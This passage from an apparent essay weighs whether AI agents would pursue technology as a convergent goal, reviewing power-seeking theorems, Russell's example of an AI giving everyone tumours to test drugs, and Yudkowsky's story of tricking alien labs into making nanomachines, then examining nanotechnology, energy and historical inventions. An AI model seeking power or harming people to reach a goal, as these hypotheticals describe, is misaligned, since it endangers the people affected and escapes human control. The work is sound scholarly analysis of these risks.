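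Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources broadly enough to include technology, such as the machines and techniques that an agent would need to turn some materials into others. Their theorem therefore covers a technology if having it would improve the result and the agent can obtain it without permanently losing other resources. But research usually uses up energy and labour permanently, and some of it fails. Delay also doesn't matter in their model, because the agent values only the final state, so the model would not fit Gallow's milk carrier.

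Another difficulty is that their agent always finds the best possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient, and aware of the laws of physics. It would still have to build machines, but it would have nothing to discover. Their worked example has no technological progress, because destroying a bit of information always yields one unit of energy and changing a bit always takes one unit.

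In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. They measure a state's power by the rewards an ideal agent could collect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. In one example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and can expect a reward of 1/2 per step, whereas an agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

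Turner and colleagues prove that if one act leaves the agent with a copy of every option that another act would, and perhaps more, then the first act is best for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best for most arrangements. The model doesn't treat technology separately, but research could count as seeking power if it led to additional states. If research delays the agent, and the agent values later rewards less, its new options are no longer exact copies of the old ones, and the theorem doesn't apply. Delay makes no difference to an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future. For such an agent, they show that most reward functions favour heading for larger sets of possible final states. As with the stopping rules for research, the case for technology is strongest for the most patient agents.

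In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting options in this way. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If agents would instead see Dreamland's states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they would choose. Counting technologies raises the same problem. A machine with a million nearly identical settings could add a million states, while a vaccine might add only a few.

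*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a more general model, in which an agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. How much the agent values one outcome need not be independent of how much it values another. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes.

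Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. If the better position widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, since they help with whatever an agent is trying to do. He also discusses survival and information, but not technology. A general-purpose technology that cost nothing would presumably qualify for the same reason.

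Real research uses resources, so an agent that chooses it usually gives up an option it would otherwise have had. Tarsney recognises that most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind. He shows that when a position is better in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it, though how small depends on the agent's goals. This gives nearly every agent a reason to do research that is safe enough and uses few enough resources, but it doesn't show that any actual research project meets either condition.

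Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first position, because the second would still leave a one-in-six chance of that outcome. An agent that cares only about achieving one outcome prefers the second, because it makes that outcome's probability a half instead of a third.

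The same could happen with a choice between technologies, such as a system that prevents asteroid impacts and a faster spaceship. Agents with different goals might all want better technology and still disagree about which technology is better. Tarsney's model doesn't guarantee the single direction of progress that the phrase "technological perfection" suggests.

The disagreement matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that convergence is easier to predict for such agents. Almost every agent would value such power highly, although one that already expected a very good result might not want to take risks for it. Bostrom's strongest claim about technology likewise concerns a singleton. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky,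 Tarsney thinks the theory may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

### How far an agent would go

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help most agents, and the second is that most agents would pursue it. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He wants money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A similar distinction applies to technology, since a drug company can pursue new medicines for decades without testing them on unwilling patients.

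In a passage that Thorstad quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living human in order to test millions of compounds. Thorstad replies that modern language models understand instructions too well to take them so literally. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. One answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it ran its own laboratories. But Russell's scenario does require that the system both want better medicine and care very little about the people it experiments on.

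Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values fairly represents the values it might have had. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could write down the opposite preference, but his upbringing made it very unlikely that he would have it. Training could likewise make some goals far more probable than others. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he says that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

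The researcher Katja Grace has raised related objections. One is that nobody knows what an agent's alternatives would be. In Gallow's terms, research might do well on a menu of three acts and badly on a menu of a thousand, most of which nobody has thought of. Another is that nobody has measured how strong these incentives are. A reason to improve technology that applies to nearly every goal could still be so weak that almost anything else outweighs it. The theorems don't settle this, because most of them show only which choice is more likely, not how much more likely.

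Grace also objects that engineers don't pick agents at random from all possible goals. This could make agents more or less likely to do research than the models suggest. A system trained to invent new batteries pursues technology directly, whether or not that goal is convergent, while one trained to answer customers' questions by the end of the day has much less reason to. Knowing what developers reward would be more informative than averaging over all possible goals.

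### Goals that disfavour technology

Goals with short deadlines give an agent little time to benefit from an invention. If Gallow's milk carrier needs 20 minutes for the trip, a vehicle that would halve the journey is worth building only if the carrier can build it in less than 10 minutes. Making the agent more intelligent helps only if that lets it build the vehicle faster.

Modest goals can have a similar effect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the economist Herbert Simon's 1956 suggestion to build agents that "satisfice", meaning that they carry out any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If existing technology is good enough, such an agent has no need to improve it. But a plan with a huge research programme may be good enough too, and the agent has no reason to reject it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that the agent could even meet its target by building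 another powerful agent to do the job. To avoid large projects, a satisficing agent would need a further preference, such as wanting to use as few resources as possible.

An agent could also object to technology in itself, an exception Bostrom lists in his footnote on singletons. Tarsney considers agents with a similar aversion to seeking power. He argues that if nobody knows anything about an agent's goals, it is natural to think an aversion is no more likely than an equally strong attraction. The possibility of aversion then makes it impossible to be certain what an agent will do, but it may not change the overall tendency.

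Developers could try to train an agent to be averse to advancing technology, but they would have to decide what the aversion should cover. If it covered only the agent's own research, the agent could still buy a new technology or pay someone else to develop it. If it covered any improvement in the agent's methods, the agent might refuse to learn a quicker route to the grocery store.

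## How far nanotechnology, energy and space industry could improve

Whatever an agent wants, research helps it little if its technology is already close to the best that physics allows. The agent with a 1% discount rate did research for 91 years under a ceiling of 1,000. If the ceiling were only twice the starting level, it would stop after 22 years, when it was 1.8 times as productive as at the start. Technologies differ greatly in how much they can still improve.

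### Arguing from known physics

The engineer Eric Drexler, who introduced the term "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for building with atomic precision, uses a method he calls exploratory engineering to estimate how far technology could improve. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, designs made this way lead to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

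Drexler's usual example is the rocket. In an essay excerpted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he notes that early twentieth-century engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion but lacked the metalworking and expertise to build large aerospace vehicles. The Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was still able to show that rockets could leave the Earth. Drexler claims the same status for his own work in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*.

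An exploratory engineer designs a device simple enough to analyse with accepted physics and makes cautious assumptions wherever the numbers are uncertain. If the design would work, its performance is a lower bound on what is possible, since later engineers may find something better. But a design with even one fatal flaw sets no bound. In the abstract of a Santa Fe Institute seminar, Drexler describes the questions the method can answer as "limited but illuminating".

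It doesn't show how to build the device, what development would cost or how long it would take. It gives an estimate of the new cost per task, c₁, in the earlier inequality, pN(c₀ − c₁) > R, but not of the chance of success, p, or the cost of the research, R.

### Drexler's nanofactories

Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis, applies the method to molecular nanotechnology. Its central proposal is a desktop-sized factory in which tiny machines hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a process Drexler calls mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, whereas in ordinary chemistry they drift about in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet. Larger machines would join the resulting parts into bigger ones, up to products large enough to see, including more factories. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group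 formed later to develop the idea, expected such a factory to run on electricity and simple raw materials such as natural gas or propane.

Drexler bases his claims about speed partly on scaling. A part that moves at the same speed over a millionth of the distance can make a million times as many movements per second. A factory built from such parts could therefore produce a million times as much per kilogram of machinery. He also expects each chemical step to be about as reliable as a switching operation in a computer, and devices to perform about a million steps per second.

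Even at that speed, one device that added two atoms per step would need about 800 million years to make a gram of diamond, because a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Making a gram in an hour would take about seven trillion devices, which is why the proposal depends on factories that can build more factories.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought such machines were physically impossible. Many atoms take part in a chemical reaction, and he assumed that a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that these fingers, also made of atoms, would be too bulky to fit into the space (the "fat fingers" problem) and that the atoms they held might not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

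Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He says that he never proposed such fingers, and that a machine only has to position the reacting molecule as a whole, because bonds to neighbouring atoms hold the molecule's other atoms in place. Enzymes, and the ribosomes with which cells build proteins, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

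Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work only in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that controlling the positions of molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules that should not react would never come into contact. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

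Smalley's fingers objection fails against the design Drexler actually proposed. His objection that only a short list of reactions would work is harder to answer on paper, because it depends on how many reactions work in practice, and in 2003 neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to many experiments.

A committee reviewing the US government's nanotechnology programme faced the same lack of evidence. Its report, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge. It compared them both to Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and to studies of space elevators, which would need cables of a material that nobody can yet make. The committee noted that some enzymes work well outside the normal conditions of life, which weakens Smalley's point about water. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict such factories'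 range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. Calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The foundation Open Philanthropy likewise found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or when it might arrive.

### Placing atoms in the laboratory

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Most of its work consisted of computer simulations. In one study, a tool was supposed to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but pulling the tool away tended to pull the carbon off too. The best version failed in four of five simulated attempts. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time.

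The physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham agreed to attempt the experiments, but his team gave up on diamond after about ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image atom by atom that the researchers could not have told whether an operation had worked. They turned to silicon and made a tiny switch that a probe could flip by mechanical force.

The newest experiments, by CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, also use silicon. *Mechanosynthesis* describes Freitas and Merkle as conceptual contributors to this work as well as coauthors. The company reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a sharp tip over a flat surface. Its researchers scatter tall molecules on a surface and hold a flat silicon chip above them. Each upright molecule can both image the chip and react with it.

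Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used molecules that each carry two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. Working in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero, they removed two hydrogen atoms from a silicon chip to make a place where carbon could bond. They then removed the iodine from a molecule and lined the molecule up with that place. With the voltage switched off, they brought the chip and the molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When they drew the chip back, the carbon pair stayed on it.

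This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They repeated it with fresh molecules to make an X-shaped pattern of nine pairs. They also put a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, which nobody had reported on silicon before. Building two such chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 70% of the time.

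The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on the choice of molecule and surface. On bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon pair behind only 54% of the time, and in many of the other attempts it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Blue and colleagues then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more strongly. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

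These results count against Smalley's suggestion that precise chemistry of this sort needs a liquid and something like an enzyme. They are much weaker evidence about how long his list is, because they cover only a few reactions on one material. The company's researchers also identify what they made mostly by comparing microscope images with simulations, so confirmation by another laboratory would be valuable.

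A factory would need to be far more reliable. At a 97% success rate per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is less than one in ten trillion. For a 50% chance of completing a million steps, the error rate must be below about one in 1.4 million, unless the machine can find and repair its mistakes. Blue and colleagues demonstrated a simple repair by picking up a stray silicon atom. But each molecule delivers one carbon pair, chemists make the molecules by ordinary synthesis, and nothing in the experiments yet resembles a machine that makes its own tools.

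### The energy needed to erase a bit

Computing has a limit that follows directly from thermodynamics. Resetting a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, so at temperature T they receive heat of at least

kT ln 2

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived a lower limit on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

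Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip from 2022, at about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second on 700 watts. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. This comparison overstates the room for improvement, because an ordinary circuit erases many bits during one multiplication. If it erases a thousand bits per operation, the chip could still become about 240,000 times more efficient.

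Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept or undid its intermediate results could in principle use less energy, and a colder computer would need less energy to erase each bit. But the formula does not show how to build a machine that comes near the limit. The National Research Council noted that the silicon transistor will stop working if engineers shrink it towards the size of atoms, so further progress may depend on a different device.

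Data storage is closer to its likely limit. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper on settling the universe, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describe the densest storage they find reasonably imaginable. It is a diamond that encodes each bit as one of two carbon isotopes, and it would hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. Experimenters had already stored a small amount of data in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. The diamond would store data only about 80 times more densely, although storing data in DNA cheaply and reading it quickly are separate problems.

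### How much energy there is

Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The sunlight reaching the Earth is more than 8,000 times present human use, and the Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 460 years and the Sun's whole output in about 1,540 years.

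Most of this room for improvement lies in collecting more energy, which serves Bostrom's goal of acquiring resources as much as technological perfection. Converting sunlight more efficiently can add comparatively little. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that one third of the sunlight that hits their collectors becomes useful energy, so perfect collectors would only triple the supply.

Fuels leave more room for improvement. Splitting uranium-235 turns about 0.09% of its mass into energy, and fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen turns about 0.37%. Matter and antimatter turn entirely into energy when they meet, but making the antimatter would take at least as much energy as an agent got back. Antimatter is therefore useful mainly as a light way to store energy, for instance on a spacecraft.

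### Taking Mercury apart

Collecting most of the Sun's output would take a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the star. Astronomers have looked for such structures around other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg propose a swarm of separate mirrors and collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, built from Mercury itself. Turning half the planet's mass into reflectors would provide 3.9 kilograms for every square metre of a sphere at that distance, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They consider this ample, since most of each mirror could be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

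Armstrong and Sandberg describe a plan to dismantle Mercury and turn its material into solar collectors in orbit. It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. Machines use a tenth of the energy collected to throw material into space, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost. Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which the machines use to lift more material and build more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

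By their figures, a square metre of collector provides enough energy in a year to lift the material for more than a hundred others. They argue that the details matter little as long as this feedback loop works, and a simplified version of their calculation largely supports this. With their assumptions, it gives a total of about 33 years. The total would rise to about a century if the same energy lifted only a hundredth as much material, or to a little over two centuries if processing took 50 years instead of five.

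Heat may be a more serious constraint. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core, but their energy budget implies a larger problem. Over the last four years, the nine tenths of the energy not used for lifting would average about 10²³ watts. If all of it became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Even a tenth of that heat would make Mercury's surface hotter than the Sun's.

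If the machines had to keep the surface below 1,000 kelvin, they would need about 12,000 years to get rid of that tenth, assuming the planet kept its present surface area. Processing the material in orbit, launching it while still hot or building enormous radiators could shorten this considerably. The energy supply would allow the work to finish in decades, but the machines might have to wait for the planet to cool. A 12,000-year delay would hardly matter to an agent with cosmic aims, but an agent that discounts the future at 1% a year would place almost no value at the outset on a swarm finished that late.

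### Launching the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg then consider using the swarm's energy to send self-copying probes directly to every galaxy within reach. A fixed launcher would supply the initial speed, and each probe would carry only the fuel needed to slow down. The part that copies itself would weigh 30 grams. They allow for collisions with dust by sending 40 probes to each galaxy at 99% of the speed of light, or two at the lower speeds. The table gives the number of probes and how long the swarm would take to collect the energy to launch them, both for this design and for one whose self-copying part weighs 500 tonnes.

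| Means of slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with 30 g copier | Probes | Energy collection, 30 g copier | Energy collection, 500 t copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
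| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

(The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to distant galaxies.)

The six hours in the paper's title are the time needed to collect the energy for the fusion version. Launching the probes in that time would mean sending off about 70,000 every second. A magnetic gun that accelerated a probe to half the speed of light at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be about 1.4 billion kilometres long, roughly the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid building such a long gun. They do not expect anyone to follow this exact plan, and argue that most parts of it have alternatives.

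### Automation and replication

Armstrong and Sandberg make two assumptions that have no such alternatives: that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. They think a major government could already set up a small mining operation on Mercury, at great expense. Their plan is to automate such an operation fully and have it build more of itself.

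Living things show that self-copying machines are possible. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, as a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. But an acorn grows with soil, air and water around it, and produces only oak trees and more acorns. A probe would have to land on an asteroid, extract every element it needs and build computers, rockets and launchers. The 30-gram estimate is based on the size of seeds and assumes that the probe could do all of this too.

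Full automation is an equally strong requirement, because even a small gap would limit growth. Suppose the machines on Mercury could make everything except one component, such as a computer chip, that accounts for a millionth of the reflectors' mass. Someone would have to supply more than 150 trillion tonnes of it, and the swarm could grow only as fast as the components arrived. Self-copying factories on Earth would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

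The most detailed design that Armstrong and Sandberg cite would copy itself much more slowly than theirs. In 1980 Freitas worked out the stages by which a 500-tonne probe could copy itself, using cautious assumptions about technology. Each copy would take 500 years, largely because the probe would gather fuel so slowly. If every probe made one copy in that time, their number would grow by about 0.14% a year, so an agent with a higher discount rate would gain nothing by investing in more copies. The collectors around Mercury would more than double in number each year if they worked as planned and heat did not slow them, so even a very impatient agent would have reason to invest in them.

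## Theory and experiment in the history of technology

Drexler's method can estimate how well a machine would work, but not how much trial and error it would take to develop. If a superintelligence could do most of that work by thinking, research would require few resources and more agents would have reason to do it. The history of invention gives some idea of what thinking alone can achieve.

### Yudkowsky's alien message

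In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people learn far less from each observation than they could. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars start to flicker, one per second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. The picture contains about four million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. The second picture comes ten years later, and the third ten years after that. Scientists use the time to work out that the pictures show objects moving in a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth picture they know almost exactly what to expect.

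These scientists are only somewhat cleverer than real ones, but they have a decade to think about each frame. Yudkowsky believes a superintelligence could learn at least as much from an ordinary video. He claims it would have thought of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still favour Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But twenty bits are enough in principle to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and each picture in the story has about 200,000 times as many bits. He thinks human science is so far from this mathematical limit that it gives little reassurance about what a superintelligence could work out.

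The calculation assumes that every bit is new and relevant, though Yudkowsky acknowledges that repeated or unrelated data do not help. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, develops this objection. The twenty-first frame of the video adds almost nothing to the first 20. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, while a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance in the 1790s, with lead balls of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

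This reply is a better argument against a superintelligence knowing that general relativity is true than against it thinking of the theory. The physicist points out that the video would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, so it is poor evidence for Newton's law. But Einstein took this equivalence between gravity and acceleration as a starting point. A reader of the reply suggested that a superintelligence might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory, and so consider both from the start. To learn which was right, it would still need an observation for which their predictions differ, such as how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun, an angle of about a two-thousandth of a degree.

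Yudkowsky's own story ends with humans still relying on experiments done by aliens, though they need far fewer than the aliens would have. The humans conclude that their universe is a simulation run by these aliens, and that the aliens are neither clever nor quick. They read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. Then they trick alien laboratories into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines. All this takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion human years.

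### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued the opposite four months later in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website, The Technium. He was responding to a similar scenario, in which a new superintelligence takes hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some by email and has nanotechnology a few days later.

Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that the scientific literature does not contain enough data to explain how cells age, so nobody could find the answer by reading it. The missing data have to come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because they can't run faster than the cells themselves. Without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one,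 but someone would have to check it against real cells, which also takes time.

Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science and ask questions that people would not. He concludes only that there would be no instant discoveries, even in the first year. A patient agent could still make discoveries later, since it would lose little by waiting for cells to grow. In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that persistence and imagination often achieve more than a high IQ. The need for persistence is less of a problem for an AI, which could presumably repeat an experiment as often as necessary without getting bored.

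Protein folding has since given both sides some support. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them, so the existing data held much more information than biologists had extracted. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades.

Neither essay examines how people made particular inventions. To study this, it helps to ask what theory the inventors had, how many trials they needed, and what they learned from the trials that they had not learned from theory.

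### Inventions that began with theory

Radio is perhaps the best example of theory preceding experiment. In an 1865 paper, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used earlier electrical measurements to calculate that electromagnetic waves should travel at 310,740 kilometres per second. This was within 2% of a then-recent measurement of the speed of light, and he concluded that light was such a wave. His equations also allowed waves much longer than those of light, but he did not explain how to make them.

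Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in Karlsruhe more than 20 years later. He made sparks jump across a gap in one circuit and watched for tiny sparks in a separate loop of wire. At first the theory was more reliable than the experiment. Hertz's measurements suggested that the waves travelled more slowly along a wire than through air, which contradicted Maxwell's theory. Researchers in Geneva later repeated the work in a larger hall, where reflections interfered less, and found that the two speeds were the same.

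Hertz also noticed that ultraviolet light made it easier for the sparks to jump, which Maxwell's theory could not explain. This was an early sign of the photoelectric effect, which Einstein explained in 1905 by treating light as separate packets of energy. Someone who had only perfected Maxwell's theory would have had no reason to expect the effect.

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 is another case of successful prediction. It was a gun-type bomb, which fired one piece of uranium-235 into another to start a chain reaction. Its designers were so confident that they never tested a complete bomb, but they had tested its parts and spent years measuring how uranium behaves.

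In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. The right figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times as much. Their reasoning was good, but they had to guess how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, because nobody had a pure sample to measure. By January 1945, Frisch was dropping a piece of uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly, so that for a fraction of a second there was enough uranium together to sustain a chain reaction.

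The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bombs, also planned a plutonium gun. In 1944, Emilio Segrè's group tested plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples. These neutrons would start the chain reaction before the gun's two pieces of plutonium came fully together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that reactors might produce a troublesome form of plutonium, but no one could know how much without measuring it. The project gave up the plutonium gun that July.

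The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides at once. In early tests the collapse was uneven, with jets of material running ahead of the rest. The researchers fired many test charges around metals substituted for plutonium, and followed the collapse with X-ray photographs or a radioactive source at the centre. They still thought a full test was necessary, and carried out the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. In a betting pool before the test, physicists' guesses for the size of the explosion ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. For many years the official figure was about 21,000 tons. The closest guess was 18,000, by Isidor Rabi, who had joined the pool late and taken one of the few numbers left.

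By 1954, nuclear weapon designers had much better theory and faster computers than in 1945, but they still made a large mistake. They expected the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to release the equivalent of about six million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would do almost nothing.

### Inventions that ran ahead of theory

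The chemist Fritz Haber had good theory for only part of the problem of making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Thermodynamics let him calculate how much ammonia the gases would form at a given temperature and pressure. High pressure increases the yield, because four molecules of gas turn into two. Low temperature does too, because the reaction gives off heat, but it also makes the reaction extremely slow. Haber needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and no theory could predict which one would work.

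In 1909 Fritz Haber showed the chemical company BASF that osmium could catalyze the synthesis of ammonia, but osmium was far too rare for industrial use. Alwin Mittasch's team at BASF then tested about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 experiments by 1912. Pure iron had been disappointing, but a sample of Swedish iron ore worked well, and the team discovered that impurities in the ore were helping. They eventually settled on iron with small amounts of other oxides added. Chemists could not explain in detail how the iron splits nitrogen molecules until the second half of the twentieth century.

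Carl Bosch, who led the work of scaling up Haber's apparatus to a factory, met another surprise when his steel reactors burst after a few days. Hot hydrogen under pressure had removed the carbon that made the steel strong. Bosch solved the problem by lining the reactors with soft iron and drilling small holes in the outer steel so that leaking hydrogen could escape. BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913.

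When the Wright brothers began designing gliders, the relevant physics was already known. By 1845, Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes had written down equations that describe how air flows around a wing. But nobody could solve them for a real wing, so designers used tables of measured lift. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

That autumn they built a wooden wind tunnel less than two metres long and tested as many as 200 small model wings in about two months. They found that long, narrow wings gave more lift for the same drag than short, wide ones. They also concluded that a standard eighteenth-century number in the lift formula was about 50 percent too high. This error explained part of the missing lift, and most of the rest was missing because they had used a table for one shape of wing to design another.

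The Wrights could not learn from their wind tunnel how a whole glider would handle. In 1902 they made between 700 and 1,000 glides, in which the new glider sometimes slid sideways out of a turn and spun into the sand. They might have foreseen this problem from the mechanics of a banked wing, but they learned of it from the crashes, and fixed it by making the tail movable.

Steam engines had the least theory behind them. When Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712, natural philosophers knew that air has pressure and that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum, but they did not know what heat was. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine in the 1760s, James Watt found that most of its steam went into reheating the cylinder, which cooled at every stroke. He solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, but he had to wait for better machine tools because nobody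 could bore a large enough cylinder accurately.

Around 1770, John Smeaton improved Newcomen's steam engine by building a small one and changing one part at a time, in over 100 experiments. He had found that typical engines near Newcastle raised about 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. By the 1840s, the average pumping engine in Cornwall raised more than ten times as much. Most of this progress owed little to thermodynamics, which Sadi Carnot founded in 1824 by asking how much work an ideal engine could get from heat. Few engineers read him at the time. They could have learned from his theory the most work an engine could do with a given amount of heat, but not how to make a boiler that could hold high-pressure steam without bursting.

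The table summarises what the trials supplied in each case. Its last column is a judgement, based partly on what later scientists learned to calculate.

| Invention | Theory beforehand | What the trials supplied | Could better reasoning have replaced them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Existence and speed of the waves | A way to make and detect them | Mostly |
| Gun-type bomb | Chain reactions and basic design | Properties of uranium-235 | Not without a sample |
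| Implosion bomb | Chain reactions and basic design | Plutonium's stray neutrons, how evenly the metal collapsed | Partly, with fast computers |
| Ammonia | Amount formed at each temperature and pressure | A cheap catalyst, hydrogen's effect on steel | Partly, with quantum mechanics |
| Aeroplane | Equations nobody could solve | Lift and drag of each wing, faults in handling | Mostly, with fast computers |
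| Steam engine | Air pressure and condensation | Where heat was lost, the best proportions | Partly, with a theory of heat |

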